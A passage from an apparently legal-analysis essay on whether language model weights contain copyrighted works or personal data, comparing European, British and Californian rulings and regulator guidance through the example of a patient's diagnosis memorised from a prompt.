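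Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because earlier versions of Stable Diffusion had generated images with Getty watermarks. A watermark looks much the same on every picture, and this repetition makes a model more likely to memorise it.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The Munich and English courts reached different results partly because of the evidence. GEMA could show the Munich court the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. Getty maintains that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy, so its argument didn't require it to find any particular photograph in the weights. Lemley and Cooper also note that the English court was considering a different kind of model.

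The statutes differ too. The German court had to decide whether someone had reproduced the lyrics in any form. The English court had to decide whether an imported object was an infringing copy, so it mattered where the weights were. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stable Diffusion's weights enter the UK only when someone downloads the model. The web version runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe even if Getty won its appeal.

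Neither court seems to have required that a person be able to read a copy directly. The Munich court accepted a comparison between weights and MP3 files, which nobody can listen to without a player. The English judge rejected Getty's claim because she found no copy in the weights, not merely because weights are numbers, so a case about a model that does contain a copy could end differently.

Her reference to "patterns and features" is harder to reconcile with the Munich ruling, because it implies that a model either learns patterns or stores works. But a memorised lyric is also a pattern in the weights, strong enough that the model gives a particular sequence of words a far higher probability than any alternative. Calling the weights patterns settles whether they store anything only if no pattern, however strong, can be a copy. In that case, the Munich court was wrong and premise 2 is right.

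### Appeals and other courts

IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that in December 2025 the English judge allowed Getty to appeal on secondary infringement. She said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally. Getty was due to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

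A win for Getty wouldn't necessarily refute premise 2. If weights can be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy of a work, Stability could be liable because of how it made them. For user prompts, that ruling would be more relevant to premise 5, that legal duties attach only to what a provider keeps and not to the act of training.

The EU Court of Justice could settle whether weights count as a stored copy under EU law, but it probably won't do so soon. The Munich judges saw no need to refer GEMA's case to it, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025). The first generative AI case to reach the Court came from Hungary, where the news publisher Like Company claims that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and reproduced them in Gemini's answers.

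On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he didn't regard training as an "online use" of them, which is what the publisher's right covers. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he nevertheless took the provisional view that training involves acts of reproduction. His advice isn't binding, but if the judges follow it, they will decide the case without ruling on whether weights contain copies.

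American courts haven't yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised, according to Lemley and Cooper. Several have rejected a broader claim, that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. The judge in *Kadrey v Meta* called that claim "nonsensical". The US Copyright Office, however, considers anything contained in weights a fixed copy, because the weights are fixed in a physical medium.

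### How likely an output has to be

A model may produce a text every time someone asks for it, once in a thousand attempts, or never. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argued that a model is a copy of any training text it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper (2026) took a narrower view, predicting that American courts would probably find a copy only if extracting the work takes relatively little effort.

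Lemley and Cooper start from the US Copyright Act, under which a copy must be stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work from it, with the help of a machine if necessary. They don't think the stability of weights is enough. Microsoft Word is also stable, and a user can produce any novel with it, but nobody would say that Word contains every novel, because the user has to type in the whole text to get it out. In their view, whether weights contain a copy of a work therefore depends on how much the user has to put in to get the work out.

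By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B contains the first Harry Potter book, because it reproduced the book from a short piece of the opening. Given any 50 tokens of the book, the model has more than a 95% chance of continuing with exactly the next 50. It probably doesn't contain *Sandman Slim*, because the same method failed on that book.

A passage that appears once in 1,000 attempts is harder to classify. One argument is that the model creates the passage when it produces it, because if the model contained that output, it seems that it would also have to contain the other 999 and, by the same logic, more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the outputs differ in how likely they are to recur. In another 1,000 attempts the memorised passage would probably appear again, while each of the others might have had only a one-in-100-million chance and would probably not. Coincidence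 can't explain the difference, since Cooper and other colleagues measured probabilities between 10^−27 and 10^−16 for books that a model had not seen in training.

Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that there is no legal copy if extraction takes thousands of attempts. But the number of attempts can be misleading. If a 50-token passage has a 0.1% chance of appearing word for word, the average probability per token is the fiftieth root of 0.001, or about 87%, so the model gives the right token a high probability at almost every step. A program that searches for the most likely passage, instead of picking tokens at random, may therefore find it on the first try. Lemley and Cooper accept that many passages with a probability of 0.1% are easy to retrieve in this way.

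As a result, unchanged weights could come to count as a copy if researchers find a better extraction method. Lemley and Cooper call this result unsatisfying. They would prefer a rule based on what models produce, under which an unseen copy in the weights wouldn't infringe. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss.) Their reading of current law still contradicts premise 2 as a general rule, because it treats some weights as copies of some works.

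### From song lyrics to prompts

The Munich court's finding that weights can hold content isn't limited to songs. If the clinic's provider trains an adapter on the clinic's pricing rules, and the adapted model reproduces the pricing formula whenever the manager asks for it, the provider could hardly deny storing the formula just because it is now in the form of weights. A patient's note that the provider used once in training the shared weights is more like *Sandman Slim*. Unless someone finds a way to extract the note, a court applying Lemley and Cooper's test would probably find no copy of it.

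The rest of copyright law is poorly suited to prompts. Copyright protects original expression, not facts such as "Mr Hale has sarcoidosis". The test for infringement also compares wording. An output that describes Mr Hale's illness to a stranger in completely new words may copy nothing, but it still reveals his diagnosis. An answer could also reveal the pricing formula by applying it correctly without quoting it. A finding that weights contain no copy of a prompt would therefore do little to reassure the patient or the clinic.

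Europe's text and data mining exceptions and fair use in the United States permit some copying of copyrighted works without the owner's consent, but they don't release a provider from a promise to keep a business secret or give it permission to use someone's medical details.

Neither court decided whether weights are personal data or confidential information. GEMA's personality-rights claim was about ChatGPT attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters, and the court dismissed it. Simmons & Simmons expect the dispute over storage to affect data-protection law anyway, and favour the view of Hamburg's data-protection regulator that language models don't store personal data. The GDPR can apply without a copy, however, so a judge could accept the English court's description of weights and still have to decide whether they contain information about Mr Hale.

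## Whether information inside a model is personal data

According to premise 3, what remains in a model's weights after training is not personal data. If this is true, Mr Hale cannot use the GDPR to make a provider remove his diagnosis from the weights. The data-protection authority of one German state endorsed this view in July 2024. Five months later, the board that represents all the EU's data-protection authorities rejected it as a general rule.

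### The Hamburg paper

The best-known official case for premise 3 is *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper from Hamburg's data-protection commissioner (HmbBfDI). It puts forward three theses. The first is that storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR, because the model contains no personal data. The second is that people therefore have no rights of access, correction or erasure over the model itself, although they do have them over the prompts and answers of a chatbot that uses it. The third is that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, but a violation during training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

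The commissioner distinguishes the model from the AI system around it, which may include filters, a database and a search tool. A chatbot's correct answer about someone does not by itself show that the model contained the information, because the chatbot may have found it on the web.

The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") enters a model as the tokens M, ia, Mü, ller, hat, gel, ogen and a full stop. The same tokens can occur in other words, such as "Mü" in "Mühe" (effort) and "gel" in "gelb" (yellow). HmbBfDI argues that the relationships a model learns between tokens, which it calls embeddings, reflect patterns of language and contain no information about Mia Müller. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because the right key restores an encrypted file in full, while no key restores all of a model's training data.

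The commissioner then compares tokens with items the EU Court of Justice has accepted as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and the coded strings that record a web user's advertising choices. It reads each of these as serving to point to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. The token "ller" has no such function, and neither do its statistical links to other tokens. The commissioner concludes that nothing in the model relates to a person, so a provider's means of identifying people make no difference.

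Researchers had already extracted personal details from models, but HmbBfDI doubts that this proves storage in the legal sense, because a model can produce a true statement by coincidence. To rule that out, an attacker has to compare the output with the training data, which outsiders seldom have. Under *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment about IP addresses, a person is not identifiable if identification would be illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The commissioner thinks attacks on language models could be both illegal and disproportionate, partly because getting round a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. One research team had put the cost of its attack at $200, but that covered only the 25 million queries, not the team's expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

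Denmark's authority took a similar view in its October 2023 guidance for public bodies. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only totals and conclusions. According to *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* by Francis, Do and Gray, the authority accepted that some attacks can re-identify people in the training data. The authority would treat a successful attack as a data breach but still would not classify the model as personal data.

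### Can a pattern in the weights relate to Mr Hale?

The description of tokens is accurate, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A hospital database also stores Mia Müller's name as bytes, which relate to her only in combination. David Rosenthal, a Swiss lawyer, makes a similar objection in VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) and adds that the commissioner looked only at embeddings, although a model also holds associations in its other layers. His example is Donald Trump's date of birth, which OpenAI's GPT-4o gave reliably without a search tool or an attack. The date was not in the question, so it must have come from the model.

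As with the MP3 file in the Munich case, it doesn't matter that nobody can read the weights directly. A scanned CV stored as raw numbers is still personal data. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, also reject the Danish comparison, because nobody can get facts about a person by typing their name into a statistical report. They point out that personal data need not be accurate, just as a blurred photograph can still identify someone.

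Nolte and colleagues also edited an open model, GPT-J 6B, so that it completed a sentence about the US president's last name with "Macron" instead of "Trump". Its answer about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. The weights therefore held the fact in a form that researchers could target. But a reworded question still produced "Trump", so the edit had not completely removed the fact.

It is less obvious how a pattern in the weights can relate to Mr Hale when no part of it contains his name. Rosenthal argues that the prompt serves as the means of identification. A question containing Mr Hale's name picks him out, and the model supplies the diagnosis. Rosenthal compares the weights to a vault and the prompt to its key. HmbBfDI accepts the same reasoning for a library card number, which it treats as personal data for anyone who can look up the holder in the library's records.

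Rosenthal follows the "relative approach", under which whether information in a model is personal data depends on who has the information and what means they are reasonably likely to use. The EU Court returned to this question in *EDPS v SRB*. A company that uses a model only to reformat invoices would have no reason to ask it about Donald Trump, so for that company the model would not contain his personal data. The provider of a public chatbot must expect questions about public figures, but on Rosenthal's account it could take the position, until such questions turn up, that nobody will ask about anyone else.

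That is generous to providers. People look up neighbours, tenants and job applicants online, and a provider with very many users can hardly assume that none of them will use a chatbot to do so.

VISCHER also suggests testing whether a fact is in a model by varying the question and the randomness setting and checking whether the answer stays the same. At three randomness settings, GPT-4o gave the birthday of the privacy activist Max Schrems as 9, 14 and 3 October 1987. Rosenthal infers that the model contained the month and year but not the day. When the question used the name "Maximilian Schrems", GPT-4o gave 11 October with a relatively high probability, so that date was probably in the model, whether or not it is correct.

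The test is easy to run, but it can give both false positives and false negatives. A model might make the same wrong guess about Mr Hale's illness every time, which would look like memorisation. A memorised diagnosis that appears only once in 1,000 attempts would look like noise. Comparing the model with one that never saw the text is more reliable, but usually only the provider can do this.

### Opinion 28/2024

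In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) and said that authorities have to decide case by case. The opinion guides those authorities, so a court could still disagree with it.

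The EDPB considers that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The parameters may look nothing like the original text and still contain information that someone can extract. Information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it or the model has inferred it wrongly.

A developer can treat a model as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

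- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by methods that succeed only some of the time
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not

A filter can reduce the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries without reducing the likelihood of extracting it directly from the model. If a provider blocks every question about a named person's health, Mr Hale's neighbour will learn nothing about his health from the chatbot, but a thief who copies the weights can run them without the filter. The EDPB therefore wants authorities to consider direct access to the model, as well as its unintended disclosure or reuse.

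Both likelihoods must be insignificant for *any* person whose data the developer used, so a model would not be anonymous if someone could extract even one person's diagnosis from it. This limits what a provider can prove with the low average rates of memorisation that Stout collected.

The standard covers the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, not every conceivable attack. That likelihood is judged by objective factors, including the nature of the training data, how the developer releases the model, what other information an attacker may have, the cost and time of getting that information, and current and foreseeable technology. A model that anyone can download may need to resist more attacks than a model that only a company's employees can use.

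The EDPB takes the word "insignificant" from *Breyer* and cites the same paragraph that Hamburg's commissioner used to discount extraction attacks. The two therefore agree on the legal standard for attacks. The commissioner applied it once to language models in general, based on the effort attacks took in 2024, whereas the EDPB requires evidence about each model.

### The evidence a developer must produce

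The EDPB lists several kinds of evidence, none of them compulsory or conclusive. A developer can show how it chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out, and whether it used differential privacy or methods that stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Code reviews and audits can show that engineers built the model as planned. The developer should also record who attacked the model, how often, by what methods and with what results.

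Suitable attacks for testing a model include membership inference, attempts to make the model repeat training text, and attempts to reconstruct training data from its responses. Passing one of these tests only shows evidence of resistance to that attack. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that isn't limited to particular attacks. But if a provider applies it by treating all of one user's prompts as a single example, it still might not protect Mr Hale, because his name could appear in prompts from his clinic, his insurer and his employer.

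An authority can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance if the documents do not convince it that the measures worked. To defend premise 3, a provider in the EU therefore has to show that the chance of anyone extracting Mr Hale's diagnosis is insignificant, not just that nobody has extracted it.

The EDPB said in its opinion that models trained on personal data are very likely to need a thorough evaluation, but it left the result open. Nolte and colleagues go further than the EDPB did, reading the opinion as implying that most such models are themselves personal data.

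### Models trained to remember prompts

The two likelihoods apply to models that retain personal data by accident. If a model's designers meant it to provide personal data about people in the training data, the EDPB holds that it cannot be anonymous, however hard it is to attack. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person using personal data from its training.

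An adapter that a provider trains on the clinic's patient letters, so that staff can ask about patients, clearly contains personal data. Restricting access to the clinic's staff makes a leak less likely but does not make the adapter anonymous, because it is designed to answer their questions about patients. An adapter that stores the manager's habits and preferences also contains personal data, but one that stores only the pricing formula does not, even though the provider designed it just as deliberately to retain content.

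A general tool for turning documents into weights is harder to classify. Its provider could argue that it designed the tool to retain documents of any kind, not personal data specifically. That defence would be weak if the provider marketed the tool to clinics, because the EDPB's description also covers models designed to make personal data available "in some way".

The ordinary test applies when a provider trains the shared weights to write better letters, because it is not designing the model to supply facts about Mr Hale. The test probably also applies when the provider uses prompts to teach the model technical knowledge after trying to filter out personal details, since any that remain are there by accident.

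### The French procedure and the German debate

France's regulator, the CNIL, has set out a procedure for applying the opinion. In July 2025, it announced recommendations based on the premise that the GDPR often applies to models because they memorise training data (CNIL, 2025). *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (CNIL, 2026) explains how providers can check whether the GDPR applies to their model. Anyone who trains a model on personal data must analyse its status, and in most cases must test whether attacks can extract personal data from it, starting with the easiest methods.

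The CNIL lists warning signs that make such tests necessary. They include names and exact dates in the training data, rare facts about individuals, duplicates, a large number of parameters for the amount of data, fine-tuning on personal data, and the ability to generate text similar to the training text. Training a chatbot on prompts like the clinic manager's would involve several of these. A model that shows no warning signs may still have memorised some of its training data.

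In one of the CNIL's examples, which resembles the clinic's case, a hospital takes a model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports after replacing the patients' direct identifiers. Simple queries then extract personal data from the public text, but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop testing and assume that the reports are equally easy to extract, or it can try stronger attacks to find out how exposed they are. The GDPR applies to the model in either case, but the further tests help the hospital decide what safeguards the medical data need.

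The CNIL also distinguishes a model from the system built on it. If users cannot reach the model through the system, and attack tests show an insignificant likelihood of extracting personal data, using the system may fall outside the GDPR even though the model contains personal data. Staff at another clinic could use a well-protected chatbot without processing Mr Hale's data, but the provider that held the weights would still have obligations towards him.

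As in copyright law, a model's status can change if someone discovers a better attack, even though its weights stay the same. The CNIL therefore tells providers to repeat their analysis regularly. A successful extraction may be a data breach, which the provider must report within 72 hours if it is likely to put people at risk. The provider is not necessarily at fault if its original analysis was sound and nobody could have foreseen the attack, but in serious cases the CNIL may still require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

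Germany's federal commissioner has also moved away from the Hamburg position. BfDI (2025) opened a consultation by stating that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data. In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, two members of its staff, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), described personal data as present in a model in an abstract form that nobody can inspect but from which the data can be extracted. The internet industry association eco replied to the consultation that using models is comparable to using anonymised data, because their outputs contain no personal information. The extraction experiments show that this claim about outputs is not true in general.

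The Hamburg commissioner may have given up its view at a hearing in Cologne about Meta. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, reports this second-hand, from two independent sources.

### California's amendment

California's legislators addressed the question by statute. The state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), gives people the right to see and delete personal information that businesses hold about them. A 2024 bill, AB 1008, was meant to clarify that such information can exist in many formats. The June draft listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024).

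Industry associations objected that weights are mathematical values that contain no personal data and cannot return any in identifiable form. The bill's author replied that models can reproduce long passages of their training data. She also compared models to compressed files, and thought that if a business used a model to compress personal information and sold it, the law should treat that like the sale of a compressed spreadsheet. The comparison is weak for a general chatbot, which does not retain most of its training data, but it fits an adapter trained to retain a customer list.

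She nevertheless agreed to replace the reference to weights with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The new wording appears in a July memo from the state's privacy agency, CPPA (2024). The trade association CCIA (2024) still requested a veto, calling the clause inaccurate and misleading and objecting that the bill did not define AI systems. The governor signed the bill on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*.

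The change of wording left it unclear whether the law treats personal information as present in the model itself, since a system can also include filters and an interface. Francis and colleagues point out that the legislature's analysis concentrated on outputs. It suggested that a business could comply with a deletion request by stopping the system from producing the information. If the law does treat the information as present in the model, blocking the output might not be enough.

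AB 1008 therefore rules out the argument that personal information loses its protection merely by entering an AI system, but it does not settle whether the weights alone contain personal information. The word "capable" sets no express limit on the effort involved, unlike the EU's "means reasonably likely to be used". The CCPA excludes much publicly available information, such as Donald Trump's birthday, but that exclusion would not help a provider whose model had learned Mr Hale's diagnosis from a private note.

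### The British test of a motivated intruder

In the United Kingdom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) judges whether data is anonymous by considering whether a "motivated intruder" could identify anyone from it. As VISCHER describes the test, the intruder has no prior knowledge, has average skills and uses only lawful means. The ICO also considers how attractive the data is, since that affects how hard someone would try.

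### Should the law wait for disclosure?

Stout also argues in his issue brief that privacy law should apply to what a system discloses and how people use it, not to the statistical contents of a model. He bases this mainly on US federal law, which has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Separate statutes cover health care, credit reports, children's online services, financial institutions and video providers. Each applies to particular organisations and acts, and none treats weights as a record about a person. The Federal Trade Commission has a broader power over unfair practices, but it must show substantial injury to consumers, and Stout argues that weights injure nobody until a model produces an output.

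If the clinic were American, the health privacy statute HIPAA would apply to it, but generally not to the provider of a consumer chatbot, unless the provider was working on the clinic's behalf. The manager might break the law by pasting in Mr Hale's note even if HIPAA did not cover the provider's weights.

Stout also argues on policy grounds that treating models as stores of personal data would burden a useful technology to reduce a small risk, and would tempt regulators to treat invented statements as leaks. He is right that an invented diagnosis is not evidence of memorisation. But it may still be personal data once the chatbot presents it as a fact about Mr Hale. Rosenthal likewise accepts that an answer can contain personal data even if the model does not.

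"Disclosure" is too narrow a description of the law, even in the United States. Stout himself notes that the children's privacy statute restricts how long an operator keeps data and that the financial statute requires institutions to safeguard it, and both duties apply before anything leaks. He argues that California law does not expressly treat model weights as personal information. That is literally true of AB 1008, because the legislature removed the word "weights", but the replacement clause makes his broader conclusion harder to defend.

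The argument is weaker in the EU, because storage is a form of processing and needs a legal basis whether or not anyone discloses the data. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Disclosure*, treating memorisation itself as processing that requires justification. They accept that the harm grows as the information becomes easier to reach or moves into a setting where it does not belong.

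The paper's main example concerns a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about a past diagnosis. She discusses her fears with a chatbot that has a memory feature, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot never mentions cancer, but it drafts answers that refer to regular hospital visits and a health-related career break, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. The example shows that a person can be harmed even when no system repeats the original record. It is weaker evidence about model weights, because the chatbot used a written memory. Membership inference is more relevant, since it can expose someone as a patient through the weights alone.

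Stout's rule also faces the practical objection that nobody can make a diagnosis secret again after a chatbot has revealed it. Under a law that applied only from that moment, Mr Hale could get compensation for the disclosure but would have no way to prevent it.

### Mr Hale's diagnosis under each test

The table shows how each approach would probably classify the weights in two cases. In the first, anyone who asks a public chatbot about Mr Hale's health gets the answer "sarcoidosis", and the same model trained without the manager's prompt would not give it. In the second, ordinary questions reveal nothing, and only specialists with a copy of the weights and a large computing budget can recover the diagnosis.

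| Approach | An ordinary question reveals it | Only an expensive attack reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HmbBfDI | Not personal data, although the chatbot's answer is | Not personal data |
| Danish authority | Not personal data, although an attack that identifies him is a data breach | Not personal data, with the same exception |
| VISCHER | Personal data if the provider must expect questions about him | Personal data only if someone has enough reason to mount the attack |
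| EDPB and CNIL | Personal data | Personal data unless the provider shows that the likelihood is insignificant |
| ICO | Personal data | Probably not, unless people with the skills have a reason to try |
| California | The system probably contains personal information | Unclear, because "capable" has no express limit |
| Stout | Liability depends on the disclosure, not the weights | No liability for the weights alone |

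Premise 3 fails for the ordinary question under most of these approaches. Hamburg and Denmark are the clear exceptions. Even under the Hamburg paper, Mr Hale could demand that the provider deal with the chatbot's answers, but he would have no claim over the model that produced them.

The expensive attack is harder to judge, partly because "expensive" can mean several things. At the price the Hamburg commissioner mentions, $200 for 25 million queries, a thousand queries would cost less than a cent. Expertise and access to weights that a provider keeps on its own servers cost more. The attacker also needs a motive. Few people would pay specialists to discover one stranger's lung disease, but the same attack might recover thousands of diagnoses at once, which could make the cost per patient small.

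Deleting the log helps the provider here, because without the original prompt neither an attacker nor the provider can easily tell the true diagnosis from the wrong ones that the model also produces. This makes identification less likely, which is the strongest point in favour of premise 3 for a prompt that the provider used once. Deletion offers little protection when the model consistently gives one answer, because an employer or insurer may believe that answer without checking it.

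## Derived, de-identified and anonymous data

The GDPR exempts anonymous data, meaning data that do not relate to an identifiable person, but it has no general exception for data that a company has calculated from other data or removed names from. Premise 4 depends on such an exception. Under that premise, Mr Hale loses his legal protection, whatever someone can extract from the model, because weights are only derived from a chat and a chat without names is no longer anyone's chat.

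### Exam comments, spouses' names and face templates

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same exam four times. In 2010 he asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script on the grounds that it was not personal data, and the Irish data-protection authority agreed. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that both his answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data.

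The comments are derived data, because the examiner produced them by reading and judging the answers. According to the court, information, including opinions and assessments, relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. It did not matter that the examiner might not know whose script it was, because the institute could match the candidate's number to a name.

The court applied similar reasoning in case C-184/20 (2022) to an inference that nobody had yet drawn. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. These could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader might infer someone's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing the name therefore counted as processing data about sexual orientation, which the GDPR specially protects.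 By the same reasoning, a model that had learned only that Mr Hale attends a sarcoidosis support group would contain data about his health.

California's privacy statute defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of a consumer. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them itself. The inference clause fits a chatbot's stored profile of a user better than a diagnosis that a model has memorised by accident, although other parts of the definition might cover the diagnosis.

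American courts have ruled on face templates, which are more like weights. A template is a set of measurements that software calculates from a photograph. Illinois's biometric privacy law requires companies to get consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, but it excludes photographs. Google and Facebook argued that the exclusion also covered templates made from photographs. Federal judges rejected this argument in the Facebook litigation in 2016 and in *Rivera v. Google* in 2017. The judge in *Rivera* saw no reason why a scan should lose protection because the software worked from a picture instead of a live person. Both were early rulings that let the claims continue. Google later won because the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury, while Facebook settled for $650 million.

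A face template, like a set of model weights, is a list of numbers that a human reader can't interpret. But a company makes each template from one person's face in order to recognise that person. An adapter trained on one patient's history is similarly tied to one person, while a chatbot's shared weights are not. The template cases therefore show that turning a picture into numbers does not end its legal protection, but they don't show that every model contains data about everyone in its training set.

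### Legal analysis and the right to take data elsewhere

Other rules give derived data less protection. In *YS and Others* (2014), three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal notes in which officials had analysed their cases. The CJEU held that the facts about the applicants in the notes were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check whether data about them are accurate, and that an applicant can't check a legal analysis in this way. The Advocate General's opinion drew the same distinction, according to the blog EU Law Radar.

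This is hard to reconcile with *Nowak*, since an examiner's comments are also an expert's assessment of someone's case. Even if *YS* is still good law on legal analysis, it helps a provider only a little, because it treats facts about a person as personal data, and Mr Hale's illness is such a fact. The provider has a better argument about general skills. If the manager's prompt has made a model slightly better at tidying letters, the improvement contains no information about Mr Hale, and neither its purpose nor its effect concerns him in particular. It falls outside the GDPR because it doesn't relate to a person, not because it is derived.

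The GDPR also limits people's rights over some derived data. Article 20 lets people take data they "provided" to one service and move it to another. In 2017, the EU's data-protection authorities took this to include data that a service observes, such as a record of someone's activity, but not data that it infers, such as a credit score. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products such as cars access to the data those products generate. Its recitals exclude information that a company derives from that data through further investment, particularly with complex proprietary algorithms.

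On this basis, the clinic manager probably couldn't demand a copy of her personal adapter to take to a rival chatbot. She could still use her other GDPR rights over any personal data in it, because the 2017 guidance excludes inferred data only from portability. California's right to delete has a similar gap, since it covers only information a business has collected "from the consumer". Neither an inference nor Mr Hale's diagnosis, which the provider got from his clinic, clearly fits that description.

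### Coded comments in *EDPS v SRB*

Removing names leaves most of the text unchanged. When an organisation replaces names with codes and keeps the key separately, the result is pseudonymised data under the GDPR. The leading case on such data arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names.

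Several of them complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled its decision. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside. As the CJEU's *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025) explains, the court ruled on three points:

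- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so an authority doesn't have to examine its content, purpose and effect separately.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. The coding may prevent a recipient from identifying people whom the sender can still identify.
- The SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether it could identify them itself when it collected the comments. Whether Deloitte could identify them was irrelevant to that duty.

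The same comments could therefore be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that this requires Deloitte to have had no access to the key and no other way to identify the commenters, such as cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court without deciding whether Deloitte met these conditions.

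The ruling helps a company that receives chats without names more than the provider that removed the names. As long as the provider keeps the original log, it can look up the names it removed. Once it deletes the log, its legal position depends on what the edited text and its other records still reveal.

Courts have since been cautious about claims that coding makes data anonymous. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) describes a February 2026 judgment of France's highest administrative court about GERS, a company that sells health statistics. One of its databases covered 13.4 million medical consultations under 4 million patient codes. It contained no names, but it included ages, illnesses, prescriptions, visit dates and information that could identify the doctors. The CNIL had found that someone could reconstruct individual patients' treatment with ordinary spreadsheet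 software. The court agreed that the data were personal and considered it irrelevant that nobody had worked out a patient's identity.

In a British case the same month, DSG Retail argued that it had no duty to secure card numbers and expiry dates against attackers, because these were not personal data in the attackers' hands. The attackers had taken data from more than 5.6 million payment cards used in DSG's shops, and for most of the cards they obtained only those two details. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument because DSG itself could identify the customers. A provider that can identify people in its training chats therefore can't justify weak security by arguing that a hacker would see only codes.

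### The draft guidelines on anonymisation

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July, set out how to apply the court's reasoning. They are still a draft, so the final text may differ. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington.

Under the draft, data are anonymous if they do not relate to a natural person, or if that person is neither identified nor identifiable. The EDPB explains "relate to" with the test from *Nowak*, under which data can relate to a person by their content, purpose or effect. A medical record relates to the patient by its content. A car's service record can relate to the mechanic by its purpose, if someone uses it to judge his productivity. A taxi's location can relate to the driver by its effect, because it shows when the driver takes a break. The link need not be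 obvious and may appear only after further processing.

Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. In one of the EDPB's examples, a street is full of people in black suits and people with dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog, so that combination distinguishes them from everyone else.

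Whether de-identified data are personal depends on whose perspective counts. If a hospital sends patient records without identifiers to a research institute that decides for itself how to use them, the EDPB looks at whether the institute could identify the patients. But if a retailer hires an agency to analyse customer records on its behalf, the retailer's perspective applies, so records that are personal for the retailer are personal for the agency too. Inside Privacy calls this striking because Deloitte was working for the SRB, a fact the court could not take into account.

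If an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people in them, the data count as personal for that transfer, for both the sender and the recipient. This matters to a provider that trains a model on edited chats and then releases it to the public, because some of the model's users might know who a patient is even if the provider does not.

The draft uses much the same objective factors as the EDPB's opinion on AI models to assess the available means of identification. The EDPB generally accepts that people obey the law, so an illegal method may not count unless there is evidence that someone would use it anyway. A contractual ban on identifying people carries less weight and can only supplement technical protection. The EDPB also warns against relying on a "lack of motivation", because motives are hard to prove and can change, so a provider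 can't dismiss an attack merely by arguing that nobody would want information about Mr Hale's lungs.

The draft then gives three criteria for testing the data:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of details that belongs to one individual.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record to another dataset's record of the same person, with certainty or high likelihood.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, rely on the data, and be unobtainable from general knowledge.

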